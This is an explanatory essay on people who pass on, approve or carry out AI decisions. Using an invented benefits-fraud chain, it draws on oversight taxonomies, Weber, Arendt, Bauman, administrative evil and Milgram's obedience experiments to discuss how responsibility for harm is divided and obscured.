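# Human relays of AI decisions and responsibility for harm

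## What a human relay of an AI decision is

A human relay is a person who receives the output of an AI system and passes it on, approves it or carries it out. Public agencies, banks, hospitals and armies often put several such people between a system and the person its output affects. Together, the people and systems form a chain. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) note in *Humans in the Loop* that more than forty government policies in the United States require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions. Supporters expect the people in a chain to catch the machine's mistakes. Critics answer that the people mainly make it harder to say who did the harm when a mistake gets through.

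### An invented chain

An imaginary benefits agency pays 100,000 claims a month. A model gives each claim a fraud score between 0 and 1, and an analyst forwards the highest-scoring 2% (2,000 claims). A caseworker opens each one and confirms fraud, records an honest mistake (the claimant repays but pays no penalty) or clears the claimant. A team leader signs the confirmed cases in batches, and a collections office recovers the money from the claimant's later benefit payments.

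| Link | Information available | What the link may change | What the link answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claim form, wage records, payment history | The score | Nothing; the agency answers for using it |
| Analyst | Claim numbers and scores | Nothing in a single case; may report a faulty list | Sending the list complete and on time |
| Caseworker | Score, claim file, any letters from the claimant | The finding: fraud, honest mistake or cleared | The finding, and a monthly quota of files |
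| Team leader | Names, sums and the caseworker's initials | May sign or withhold a signature | The team's output and its compliance with procedure |
| Collections officer | Name, sum and reference number | The size of the instalments | The share of debts recovered |

People further along this chain know less about the case. Nobody after the caseworker opens the file, and the officer who takes the money knows the least about why the claimant owes it.

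### Transmitting, approving, reviewing and deciding

Transmitting an output means passing it on without judging it, as the analyst does by sorting the scores and cutting the list at 2,000. Approving it means giving the consent that the process needs to continue. Reviewing it means using evidence to form a view about whether it is right. Deciding means choosing between outcomes for reasons one could give. A signature proves only approval. For example, a team leader who signs sixty cases in ten minutes has approved them without reviewing any.

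Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the difference between approval and oversight in causal terms. A person is a gate if the process produces no decision without their contribution, and a switch if the process runs by default but they can stop it or alter the result. The team leader is a gate, but would be a switch if the letters went out after five days unless the team leader objected. Baum and Laux's definition of oversight also requires preparation and a real capacity to intervene so as to reduce the risk substantially, so being a gate or a switch is not enough. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case is therefore a gate but not an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who check an AI's answers to students, also holds that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

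The caseworker holds both positions, because the process waits for the caseworker's finding and only the caseworker is in a position to notice that the file contradicts the score. Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem, because someone whose job is to keep a process moving has less distance from it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation who looks at patterns across many cases.

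They also ask whether the person forms a judgement independently of the system or through it, which they test by asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement by other means. A caseworker who reads the file before looking at the score could have done so, but one who has spent two years learning from the scores what a fraudulent claim looks like perhaps could not, even when overriding the model. A second opinion is most useful where its mistakes differ from those of the first, so the person's independence matters a good deal to whether a chain provides any check.

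### How much the person's answer can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies the same arrangements by how the human's answer can affect the output. It borrows the oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that runs by itself but at certain points sends a question to an outside source, here the person, and continues with whatever answer it gets. A question counts as a real query only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The power to halt the program with no output does not count.

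This gives three types of arrangement, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner:

- In trivial monitoring the program makes no real queries. The planner shows the driver one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer to it is the output. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. (Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.)
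- In involved interaction there are several real queries, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver says "I want to visit my sibling", the planner asks when, with whom and carrying what, and it may end by suggesting a train. (This is a Turing reduction.)

The caseworker's choice between three findings is an endpoint action. The team leader can only sign or refuse, which makes the role trivial monitoring, although Baum and Laux would place the same person firmly "in the loop". The two taxonomies differ because Baum and Laux's depends on whether the process needs the person, while the other depends on whether the person can alter the content of the result. The analyst applies a fixed cut-off that a line of code could apply, and can at most hold the list back. The collections officer makes a real choice about instalments but none about fraud. No link in the chain has an involved interaction.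 That would require something like a program that prompted the caseworker partway through to say whether two wage entries came from the same employer, and then took a different path depending on the reply.

"Trivial" understates the power to stop an AI decision. In a benefits case, the claimant keeps the money if the human relay refuses to sign, which is what the claimant cares about. Chiodo and colleagues themselves call stopping a crucial safety role.

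An arrangement's type on paper can also differ from its type in use. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of SCHUFA, a German company that sold credit scores to banks. The bank appeared to make the final decision on a loan, which is an endpoint action. In practice, it relied so heavily on the score that the EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as the automated decision. The human part had, in the paper's phrase, "slipped back" to monitoring. The formal reason is that if a caseworker confirms every score above 0.9 and clears every score below it, the model and caseworker together compute a function that the model could compute alone.

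Outsiders can easily confirm that a person is present, but it is much harder for them to confirm that the person ever gets a real question from the program, since a developer can build in pointless questions or discard the answers. Chiodo and colleagues recommend more involved interaction because each query reveals part of how the machine works and gives the person another chance to object. They concede that longer exchanges make it harder to tell whose contribution produced a mistake, so an arrangement that is easier to explain also makes responsibility harder to assign. Their argument is almost entirely theoretical, and they do not compare error rates across the three types.

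### Five senses of responsibility

Suppose the wage records counted one month's pay twice, and the agency takes 900 euros from a claimant who owed nothing. The question of who is responsible can then mean at least five different things.

Felt responsibility is how responsible each person in the chain considers themselves. The collections officer may feel none. Attributed blame is how much others hold a person responsible or punish them. The claimant may well blame the officer, whose name is on the letter. Moral responsibility is whether a person deserves praise or blame, whatever anyone feels or says. Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction or a duty to compensate, and it may fall on the agency alone. Accountability is a duty to explain the decision to someone who can impose consequences.

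Much of this vocabulary goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) take four senses of responsibility from him: causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Feeling responsible is not a separate sense on their list. They suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The doubled wage entry, the score, the confirmation, the signature and the deduction all pass that test, so every link is relevant to the inquiry, but causation alone cannot rank them.

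*Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) quotes political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability: an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a similar definition to AI and finds that in too many cases nobody can question or sanction the system. This supports keeping people in the chain, since a court or an ombudsman can summon a caseworker. But *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) distinguishes being open to sanction from being able to answer. A caseworker who accepted a score with no way to assess it can be disciplined for the debt and still be unable to explain it.

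The senses of responsibility can also diverge in other ways. Adding a second signature may make the caseworker feel less responsible, even though the caseworker's grounds for confirming the decision have not changed. An employer can be liable for an employee's act without being morally at fault, as *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) notes in discussing strict and vicarious liability. People can also blame someone who barely controlled the system, a position that the anthropologist M.C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone. So an experiment in which people in a chain feel less responsible does not establish that they deserve less blame, and a court ruling against an agency does not settle how much blame its staff deserve.

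### What the word "loop" hides

Laws and sales brochures usually call these people "humans in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the action; and machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" now conceals what the person does. The remote control of a robot involves an actual loop, in which information travels from sensors to an operator and instructions travel back to the motors. In everyday speech, however, keeping a colleague in the loop means sending them news without expecting them to act. Readers can therefore assume that a person who is only informed is in control. Decision systems normally have no return path. In the benefits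 chain, the score leads to a deduction, and no information goes back to the faulty wage record. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for language that mentions a human to make a system look as good as possible without disclosing the possible drawbacks. They make an exception for systems that learn from human feedback, which do contain a loop, though it is built for learning rather than oversight.

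Wilson and colleagues' remedy is to ask what effect the human has on the decision and what work demonstrates that effect. If no effect is evident, they say, the description is probably humanwashing. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because an effect that nobody has measured may still exist, and they do not count how often the label misleads, though they propose surveys and fieldwork to find out. They are right, however, that the label alone is no reason for reassurance.

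The label also leaves out why the person is there. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles. A human may correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the person it affects, bear responsibility, serve as a sign that somebody has done something, slow the process down, keep a job in existence, or connect the system to its users. Several of these roles have value even if accuracy never improves. A caseworker who catches no errors may still give the claimant a person to argue with, and a signature that takes a week delays a deduction software could make overnight.

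### Two hypotheses and how to test them

Under the checking hypothesis, each relay is another chance to detect a wrong output and change what happens. This idea appears in the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. The checklist includes a "4 eyes principle", under which more than one person independently oversees a high-stakes decision, such as a withdrawal of funds.

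On the appearance hypothesis, relays add signatures and delay but don't change the machine's output. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an example from Poland, where the employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories that set how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

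Every debt in the invented chain carries the names of a caseworker and a team leader, so the paperwork cannot show whether they reviewed the flag or just confirmed it. Say 600 of the 2,000 flags are wrong. If caseworkers catch half of them and team leaders catch half of the rest, 150 people wrongly lose money. If team leaders check only that the form is complete, 300 people do. If both caseworkers and team leaders confirm flags routinely, all 600 do.

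Real figures can be ambiguous too. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and begin seizing tax refunds and wages. Crootof and colleagues, relying on a press report, give an error rate of 93% for accusations that no human had reviewed and 44% for those that a human had. A defender of relays can argue that review cut the error rate by more than half, while a critic can reply that almost half of the reviewed accusations were still false. This was not an experiment, so the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others from the start.

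A better measure is *d*, the share of wrong flags that a link overturns minus the share of correct flags it overturns. A caseworker who overturns 30% of flags at random catches 30% of the errors but has a *d* of zero. One who overturns 60% of wrong flags and 5% of correct ones has a *d* of 0.55. The checking hypothesis predicts a *d* well above zero at each link with the power to object, including the team leader on cases the caseworker let through. The appearance hypothesis predicts a *d* close to zero.

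Calculating *d* requires cases with known answers. The EDPS checklist suggests creating them by planting anomalies in the work, then recording how accurately and how fast operators respond. It also recommends tracking override rates and how often operators agree with each other, but these are weak evidence alone, since a low override rate could mean that the model is excellent or that the caseworker is inattentive. The checklist also includes testing operators without the system, which is more informative. This test shows whether caseworkers could have found the errors unaided, and so whether a low *d* comes from lack of skill or from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

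Even a high *d* would not settle the question of responsibility, because the people in a chain can catch many errors even if none of them can explain the ones they missed. An auditor could check for this by sampling debts that turned out to be wrong and asking each person in the chain what grounds they had for acting. If everyone cites the person before them, and the caseworker cites the score, then nobody in the chain can account for the debt.

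## How bureaucracies distance people from the harm they help cause

Sociologists and political theorists have often asked how organisations staffed by ordinary people can do great harm. One influential answer is that an organisation can divide a harmful act into steps so small and technical that the people who perform them never have to think about the whole act. This theory began with Max Weber's sociology of the impersonal official. Hannah Arendt, Zygmunt Bauman, and Guy Adams and Danny Balfour later developed it, all with the Holocaust in mind. If they are right, adding people to a chain that passes on an AI's output could make harm easier to commit.

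### Weber's impersonal official

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) described bureaucracy as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model to compare with real offices. In *Weberian Bureaucracy*, Sager and Rosser (2021) describe its core as a hierarchical, rule-bound, impersonal, meritocratic and disciplined body of professional public servants. Weber thought such a body was faster, more precise and often cheaper than alternatives such as administration by unpaid local notables.

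Officials in a bureaucracy apply calculable rules "without regard for persons". Weber wrote that a bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it excludes love, hatred and every other personal feeling from its work. He called this "dehumanized" and counted it as bureaucracy's special virtue, because a widow and the mayor's cousin get the same answer to the same claim.

In his lecture "Politics as a Vocation", Weber said that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out a superior's order as conscientiously as if he agreed with it, even when it seems wrong to him. The official objects first and obeys only if the superior insists. A political leader, by contrast, is personally responsible for what he does and may not transfer that responsibility. Weber also held that every bureaucratic act is based on a system of reasons that people can debate, whether the act applies a rule or weighs ends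 against means.

The invented benefits chain keeps the discipline in Weber's account of bureaucracy but lacks much of the rest. A collections officer who doubts a debt has no way to report that doubt back up the chain. A fraud score of 0.93 is also not a reason anyone can debate unless the agency supplies the grounds for it. Without objections and reasons, the officer's obedience is much harder to defend on Weber's terms.

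### Arendt on thoughtlessness and rule by nobody

Arendt, a German Jewish political theorist who had fled the Nazis, reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she wrote that he had no motives beyond an extraordinary diligence in advancing his career. She attributed his crimes to thoughtlessness, which she distinguished from stupidity. In her view, he knew in principle what he was doing but could not imagine it from anyone else's position. For example, he spent months explaining to his police interrogator, a German Jew, why it was not his fault that he had never risen above lieutenant colonel. Arendt called this "the banality of evil". She described it as a lesson of the trial, not an explanation or a theory, though many later writers have used it as one.

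Rule by nobody is a separate idea that concerns the organisation more than the person. Arendt's *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1960s essay that the Montréal Review republished in 2023, defines bureaucracy as the rule of offices, as opposed to the rule of one man, the few or the many. Officials routinely shift responsibility, and because each is expendable, each can truthfully say that somebody else would have done the job. First Things' *Tyranny of Nobody* quotes her later book *On Violence* on the result for the public, who have nobody left to argue with or present grievances to.

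An office full of people can still fit this description. The claimant who lost 900 euros because of a doubled wage entry can phone a named collections officer, who may well be kind. The officer can lower the instalments but can't reopen the finding.

Arendt thought none of this excused the individual. A court tries a person, not a system, so a defendant who pleads that he was only a cog must explain why he became one or remained one. She was nearly as hard on officials who said they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. She argued that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil, and that the Nazi state exploited this. Officials accepted each new anti-Jewish measure, arguing that refusing would make matters worse, until nothing worse was possible. A caseworker who dislikes the fraud model might similarly stay because a successor would check less carefully,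 but that is a good reason only as long as the caseworker keeps checking.

### Bauman on divided labour

The sociologist Bauman generalized the argument in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989). He called bureaucracy a moral sleeping pill and gave a three-part account of how it works.

The distance begins when an organisation divides an action into tasks, because the people who perform them see little beyond the neighbouring tasks. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, 2023) quotes Bauman's claim that moral dilemmas "recede from sight" when most socially significant actions pass through long chains of cause and function. People then rarely face a choice they recognise as moral, so they can contribute to harm without overriding their conscience.

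Technical responsibility then replaces moral responsibility. Superiors give orders and punish disobedience, but they also make the moral judgements that matter most to a worker's self-respect, and they judge workers by how well they do the set task. The analyst in the benefits chain can therefore feel entirely conscientious when the list of 2,000 claims goes out complete and on time. A scrupulous analyst may even worry about sending the list late without worrying about what happens to the people on it.

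Finally, bureaucracies describe people as data. An office seeking the best result at the lowest cost measures results in terms that do not distinguish one person from another, or even people from things. In the benefits chain, a claimant becomes a score, then a name and a sum, then a reference number. A letter explaining that an employer reported the same month's pay twice might have stopped the deduction, but the collections system has no field for that explanation.

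Bauman believed that moral inhibitions depend on physical closeness. He wrote that it is difficult to harm a person we touch, somewhat easier to harm one we only see at a distance, easier still to harm one we only hear, and quite easy to be cruel to someone we neither see nor hear. He was drawing on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments.

### Administrative evil

American public administration scholars Adams and Balfour built on Bauman and Arendt in *Unmasking Administrative Evil* (1998). They use "administrative evil" to mean serious harm done by people who believe they are doing their jobs properly. They wrote the book for professionals and citizens active in public affairs because they thought these people were the ones likely to take part in any future mass destruction.

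The main cause in their account is technical rationality, the habit of judging work by its efficiency and correct procedure without judging its ends. It hides the harm because everything the participants check comes out well: the letters are accurate, the deadlines are met and the cost per case is low. Hindsight reveals the harm, but staff inside a harmful process don't have hindsight. *Administrative Evil* (2023), an encyclopedia entry, observes that people can now recognise administrative evil in the Holocaust because the Nazis did it and more than seventy years have passed.

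Moral inversion occurs when people present something destructive as good and worth doing. For example, an agency can take money from people who owe nothing and justify it by the respectable aim of protecting honest taxpayers from fraud. Inversion is perhaps harder to correct than masking, because pointing out a harm may stop staff who had not noticed it but will not stop staff who think the claimants deserve it.

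Adams and Balfour think their concept applies best when complex organisations harm "surplus populations", people without the basic protections and rights that citizens of a democracy have. If so, the same chain should do more undetected damage to claimants who cannot appeal, for instance because of their legal status or language, than to those who can, even if the model's error rate is the same for both.

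### Moral distance in a chain that carries a score

Moral distance is separation in space, time, knowledge or organisation that weakens concern for the people affected. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin divide it into proximity distance, which separates people from the people their actions affect, and bureaucratic distance, which comes from how an organisation arranges its work. Each has three subtypes, and all six could occur in the benefits chain.

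| Form | Subtype | What it could look like in the benefits chain |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Physical | No link ever meets the claimant |
| Proximity | Temporal | The claimant falls behind on rent months after the caseworker closed the file |
| Proximity | Cultural | The model learned from people with one steady employer and scores seasonal workers by the same pattern |
| Bureaucratic | Hierarchy | The caseworker defers to the score as if it came from a superior |
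| Bureaucratic | Complex processes | Every link contributes to the debt and none can explain the score |
| Bureaucratic | Principlism | The team leader refuses an exception because all claimants must get equal treatment |

Principlism here means a blind attachment to rules or principles that stops people from seeing the case in front of them. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin illustrate both principlism and cultural distance with university admissions. They report that only one in twenty students in Spain gets the highest grade, so an algorithm that converts Spanish grades to the scale of a country with more generous grading underrates Spanish applicants, even though it treats all applicants alike.

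Their main example of bureaucratic distance is Amazon, which used software to rate delivery drivers and dismiss them by email. The app told one driver, a mother struggling financially because of the COVID-19 pandemic, that she was doing a "great" job before Amazon dismissed her. A human assessor might have driven such routes and understood what the figures meant, and would have had to speak to her before dismissing her.

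Villegas-Galaviz and Martin conclude that AI increases moral distance because there is no human in the loop. That fits the Amazon case, but adding a human would not always reduce the distance. A manager who clicked "confirm" on each dismissal without meeting the driver would neither see nor hear her, and would be one more person sharing the responsibility. Bauman's premises imply that a human relay reduces moral distance only through contact with the affected person or their circumstances. A caseworker who reads a claimant's letters has that contact, while a team leader who signs a list of names and sums only adds a step to the chain.

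Villegas-Galaviz and Martin also separate moral distance from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for convincing oneself that ethical principles do not apply to one's own conduct. Distance limits what a person understands, so a distant collections officer might act differently on learning how many of the debts are wrong, whereas a disengaged one would already have an excuse. The paper is conceptual and does not show how much each contributes to harm in real offices.

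### What AI changes

Matthew Young, Johannes Himmelreich, Justin Bullock and Kyoung-Cheol Kim applied Adams and Balfour's concept to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (2021). In an interview, Universiteit Leiden's *Matt Young wins Camilla Stivers Award* (2022), Young says the paper began with Bullock, who had read *Unmasking Administrative Evil* and thought it bore on the risks of AI in government. The paper's main conclusion is that public agencies' use of AI can and will create new harms and worsen existing ones, so governments need to think hard about whether to permit it and how to limit, monitor and evaluate it. Young doesn't blame the software, which he says produces outputs from what people ask of it and what they train it on. He adds that no tool will save people whose institutions are already in disorder.

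The article links administrative evil to agency theory, the study of what happens when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who may know more or want something different. Agency theorists distinguish two problems, and the benefits chain could have both without anyone wishing the claimants ill. Adverse selection arises before the choice, as when the benefits agency buys a fraud model from a vendor who knows its weak points better than the agency does. Moral hazard arises afterwards, as when a team leader can't tell whether the caseworker read the file or copied the score.

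Agency theory also suggests that AI would lower the risk when it gives the principal information that a paper office lacked, for example by recording which documents a caseworker opened or showing that seasonal workers win most of their appeals. A score given without reasons leaves the principal with less information. Much therefore depends on whether the software informs the principal, and an agency can choose this when it buys or designs the system.

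AI also changes who exercises discretion. Young, Bullock and Lecy had earlier described how automation moves discretion from street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal with the public directly, into systems, and they expected AI to speed this up. *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023) compares the AI to a street-level bureaucrat, often an indifferent one, and warns that it can make the moral dispositions in an agency too uniform. In an office of forty caseworkers, some are strict, some are kind and some are pedantic, and they may notice each other's excesses. A single model applies one disposition to every claim. Where that disposition is good, uniformity is an improvement, because claimants' outcomes no longer depend on whether they get a kind caseworker or a strict one.

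People with unusual cases are likely to fare worst. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* uses cases of automated eligibility decisions and sanctions to argue that algorithmic tools, because they govern through statistical regularities, can mishandle atypical people and obscure who is responsible. Weber had already conceded that bureaucracies can obstruct efforts to handle each case in the way that suits it.

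Heidelberg (2026) takes the most pessimistic position in *Obeying Nobody*, arguing that administrative evil is the ordinary moral condition of modern administration because procedure systematically displaces judgement. On this view, AI continues the same development, and "thoughtlessness is the design". This account seems too broad to be useful. If every office is in this condition, the concept cannot distinguish an agency that wrongly takes people's money from one that pays their pensions correctly.

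*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that AI would ideally simply continue the rationalisation that earlier digital technology brought, and that when responsibility is lost, the cause is how people designed the technology and the institution. The framework sets three conditions for avoiding this: clear and just lines of accountability must run through humans, staff must be able to verify that a system is working correctly, and agencies should keep AI out of places where it would weaken their legitimacy or their stewardship of the public interest. The benefits chain doesn't meet the verification condition at any step after the caseworker.

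The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) shows how hard it can be to choose between these positions. It compares travellers' data with risk indicators, authorises the travellers it labels "not risky" and sends the others to a human agent. Gwan Yu Tjiook, a student writing in 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), first gives the Weberian argument that such systems promise speed, consistency and less personal bias. Tjiook then sides with Dan McQuillan, who warns in *Resisting AI* (2022) that AI will deepen the thoughtlessness Arendt described.

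The evidence offered for this is that generative AI can amplify racial stereotypes and that people over-rely on AI recommendations. Both findings are relevant, but the first concerns a different kind of system, and over-reliance is not the same as moral indifference. ETIAS at least places a human where a wrong label would harm the traveller most, but that person first encounters the traveller as someone the system has labelled a risk.

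### Whether Eichmann was thoughtless

Historians have seriously undermined the portrait of Eichmann on which much of this theory rests. Bettina Stangneth studied his years in hiding in Argentina for *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*. *The Banality of Evil* (2014) reports that she found a consummate actor who reinvented himself for each new audience, and that the modest rabbit breeder who told the court he was a small cog was only his latest role. The same essay cites a letter Arendt wrote four months before the trial, in which she already looked forward to studying Eichmann's "bizarre vacuousness", so she may have found what she expected to find.

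David Cesarani's biography of Eichmann (2004) describes a man who learned to take part in genocide and chose to, rather than one who was born a fanatic. Yaacov Lozowick's *Hitler's Bureaucrats* (2002) extends the criticism to Eichmann's colleagues in the SS. Lozowick found that they were ideologically motivated, knew fully what they were doing, and were ready to do more than their orders required. This readiness is the most damaging to the theory, because division of labour might explain why an official carries out a task without thinking, but not why he looks for ways to do more of it.

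The dispute is partly over how to interpret the same facts. In 1944 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered a stop to the deportations, and Eichmann was reluctant to comply. Arendt took his reluctance as evidence of his devotion to legality, because an order to stop the killing looked like an unlawful exception in Hitler's state. Those who think Eichmann believed in the killing see his reluctance as a sign of commitment to it.

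*The Epic Bureaucrat* (2015) defends Arendt by pointing out that at her sharpest she did not treat the bureaucrat and the impassioned political actor as opposites. The Nazis welcomed paperwork and multiplied it, partly from a desire to be remembered. Another defense is that she defined thoughtlessness as failing to see things from another person's position, and a fanatic can certainly be thoughtless in that sense. I think this saves her use of the word, but not her statement that Eichmann had no motives beyond his career.

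The historians' findings also weaken Adams and Balfour's theory less than they seem to. Administrative evil is harm done by people who do not recognise it as harm, so a committed Eichmann falls outside the definition. Without its most famous example, the theory still covers its main subject, the many officials of lower rank. Arendt wrote that few people in the Third Reich wholeheartedly agreed with its late crimes but a great many were willing to commit them anyway, which is plausible, though she gives no count.

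### Dubnick's objections

Melvin Dubnick, a scholar of public administration, attacked the concept itself in 2000. According to *Reaching Into the Dark Side of Organisations* (Virtanen, Lehtonen and Raisio, 2022), he argued that Adams and Balfour mostly assert their claims without the empirical evidence to connect the facts to the theory. He also objected to their treatment of evil as an independent historical force that emerges from technical rationality, and to their account of moral inversion, which makes civil servants both unknowing and complicit. Margaret Vickers was more conciliatory and credited Adams and Balfour with identifying a phenomenon that may be old.

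Dubnick's point about evidence is strong, and the idea of a mask makes it stronger. The theory predicts that an office where administrative evil is at work will look efficient and its staff will have clear consciences, but an office that does no harm would look the same. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of the harm, such as the share of debts that tribunals later cancel.

Virtanen and colleagues defend the concept of administrative evil, though they admit it is still unclear whether it is a proper definition, a tested theory or an abstract construct. They place it between moral evil, which people intend, and natural evil, such as earthquakes. They apply it to unethical behaviour in a Finnish psychiatric hospital and to the influence of old boys' networks in Finland. The networks are an odd choice because they run on personal favour, which Weber's impersonal rules are meant to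 prevent. It will be hard to predict anything with a concept that covers both too much impersonality and too little.

Martí and Fernández (2013), whose work the same article describes, offer a more testable version. They name three arrangements that can lead to oppression: authorisation from above, division of labour into routines, and euphemism. Each can vary while the others stay the same. For example, an agency could give half its caseworkers a button marked "confirm" and the other half one marked "accuse this person of fraud", then compare how many wrong flags each group overturns.

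### Impersonality as protection

The sociologist Paul du Gay defends the impersonal official in *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000). He argues that setting aside private loyalties and enthusiasms to treat people by the rules is a moral achievement, and that it protects citizens from officials who would otherwise reward their friends or pursue their causes. In his view, critics such as Bauman see the absence of personal morality but miss the ethic of office that replaces it.

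The history of the Nazi civil service gives this defence some support. A law of April 1933 dismissed Jewish officials and political opponents, and from 1934 civil servants swore an oath to Hitler personally. A regime that selects officials by ancestry and binds them by personal loyalty has abandoned "without regard for persons", even if its forms are in order. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin also accept that distance can reduce favouritism and improve impartiality. For example, a caseworker who plays football with a claimant is too close to him to decide his claim.

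Bauman's defenders can reply that the value of impartiality depends on the rule, since officials who apply a bad rule equally will harm everyone it covers. Weber similarly conceded that formal equality before the law does not especially serve people without property.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of ignorance. Impartiality requires an official not to know, or not to care, who the claimant is, but it doesn't require ignorance of the evidence or of what the decision does. An examiner who marks anonymous scripts doesn't know the students' names but still reads their answers. Similarly, a team leader could see no names but still see the wage records, the grounds for the score and the number of past debts that turned out to be wrong. The invented chain has this the wrong way round, because the team leader has the names but lacks the evidence.

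### Ordinary harm

A benefits agency in a democracy differs from the SS in almost every way that affects blame. Its purpose is lawful, its staff can resign safely, and claimants can appeal. Even in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, when officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, the state's aim was to recover money. Comparisons with genocide therefore mislead people about motive and probably make officials less willing to listen.

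The ordinary case is harder in one way, because the error is not obvious. Courts ask soldiers to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, over which unlawfulness should fly "like a black flag", a phrase Arendt takes from an Israeli judgment. But a wrong fraud score looks like the correct scores around it, and the rule requiring the caseworker to act on it is reasonable. The caseworker fails by missing an error, which refusing orders on principle would not prevent.

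This makes the parts of the theory about knowledge more useful here than those about obedience or evil. Even without malice or ideology, divided labour can hide an error from the people who carry it out, and targets can reward them for harmful work. The historical cases can't establish whether people far along a chain also care less or feel less responsible, because the officials in them differed from other people in rank, ideology, training and fear as well as in distance from the victims. Isolating the effect of distance would require putting similar people at different points in the same chain and comparing what they do.

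## Experiments on people who pass on harmful orders

Psychologists have run experiments of roughly this kind since the 1960s, usually with electric shocks as the harm. In the more recent ones, people who relay an order generally say they feel less responsible than people who give one. There is less evidence on whether relaying an order also makes people more willing to do harm, and most of it is fifty years old.

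### Milgram's variations

Milgram told participants at Yale that he was studying how punishment affects learning. The participant, as "teacher", tested a "learner" on pairs of words and pressed a switch to shock him for each mistake. The 30 switches were labelled up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, and an experimenter urged any participant who hesitated to go on. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of 40 participants continued to the last switch.

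Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment in 1961 and 1962. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obeying meant continuing to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) did so, but the rate depended heavily on the version.

| What happened in the version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
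| Baseline: the learner cried out from another room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| The participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| The experimenter left, giving a telephone number | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
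| Two fellow teachers refused to continue | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| The participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The last row is good evidence that participants did not want to hurt anyone. They did it when somebody told them to, and mostly stopped when the instructions conflicted or their peers refused.

These experiments are also the basis for Bauman's claim that cruelty gets easier with distance, but they support only part of it. Obedience fell when the learner was in the room and fell further when the participant had to touch him. But hearing the learner cry out made no visible difference, as 25 of 40 people who heard him went to the end, compared with 26 of 40 when he did not cry out.

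The version with the highest obedience rate is the most relevant to human relays. The participant read out the word pairs while a second "teacher", also an actor, gave the shocks. The participant passed on no order, so their role was more like that of the analyst in the benefits chain, who does a necessary task alongside the harmful one. Participants "obeyed" just by continuing to read and could refuse only by walking out on a job that was harmless in itself, so some increase in obedience is unsurprising.

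### What the regression can and cannot separate

Milgram often changed several things at once. To separate their effects, Haslam and colleagues coded each version for 14 properties and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each property changes the odds of full obedience when the others stay the same:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

Here p is the probability that a participant goes to 450 volts. Each x is 1 if the version has the property and 0 if it does not, except closeness to the learner, which runs from 0 to 3. Raising x by 1 multiplies the odds by eᵇ, where b is its coefficient. The odds are about nine times as high when someone else presses the switch (indirectness, b = 2.22). They are divided by about 16 when the participant chooses the shock level (b = −2.79) and by about 12 when peers refuse (b = −2.49).

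Eight of the 14 properties had a statistically reliable effect. Properties on the experimenter's side and the learner's side had similar predictive power, which is a problem for any theory based only on authority or only on distance from the victim.

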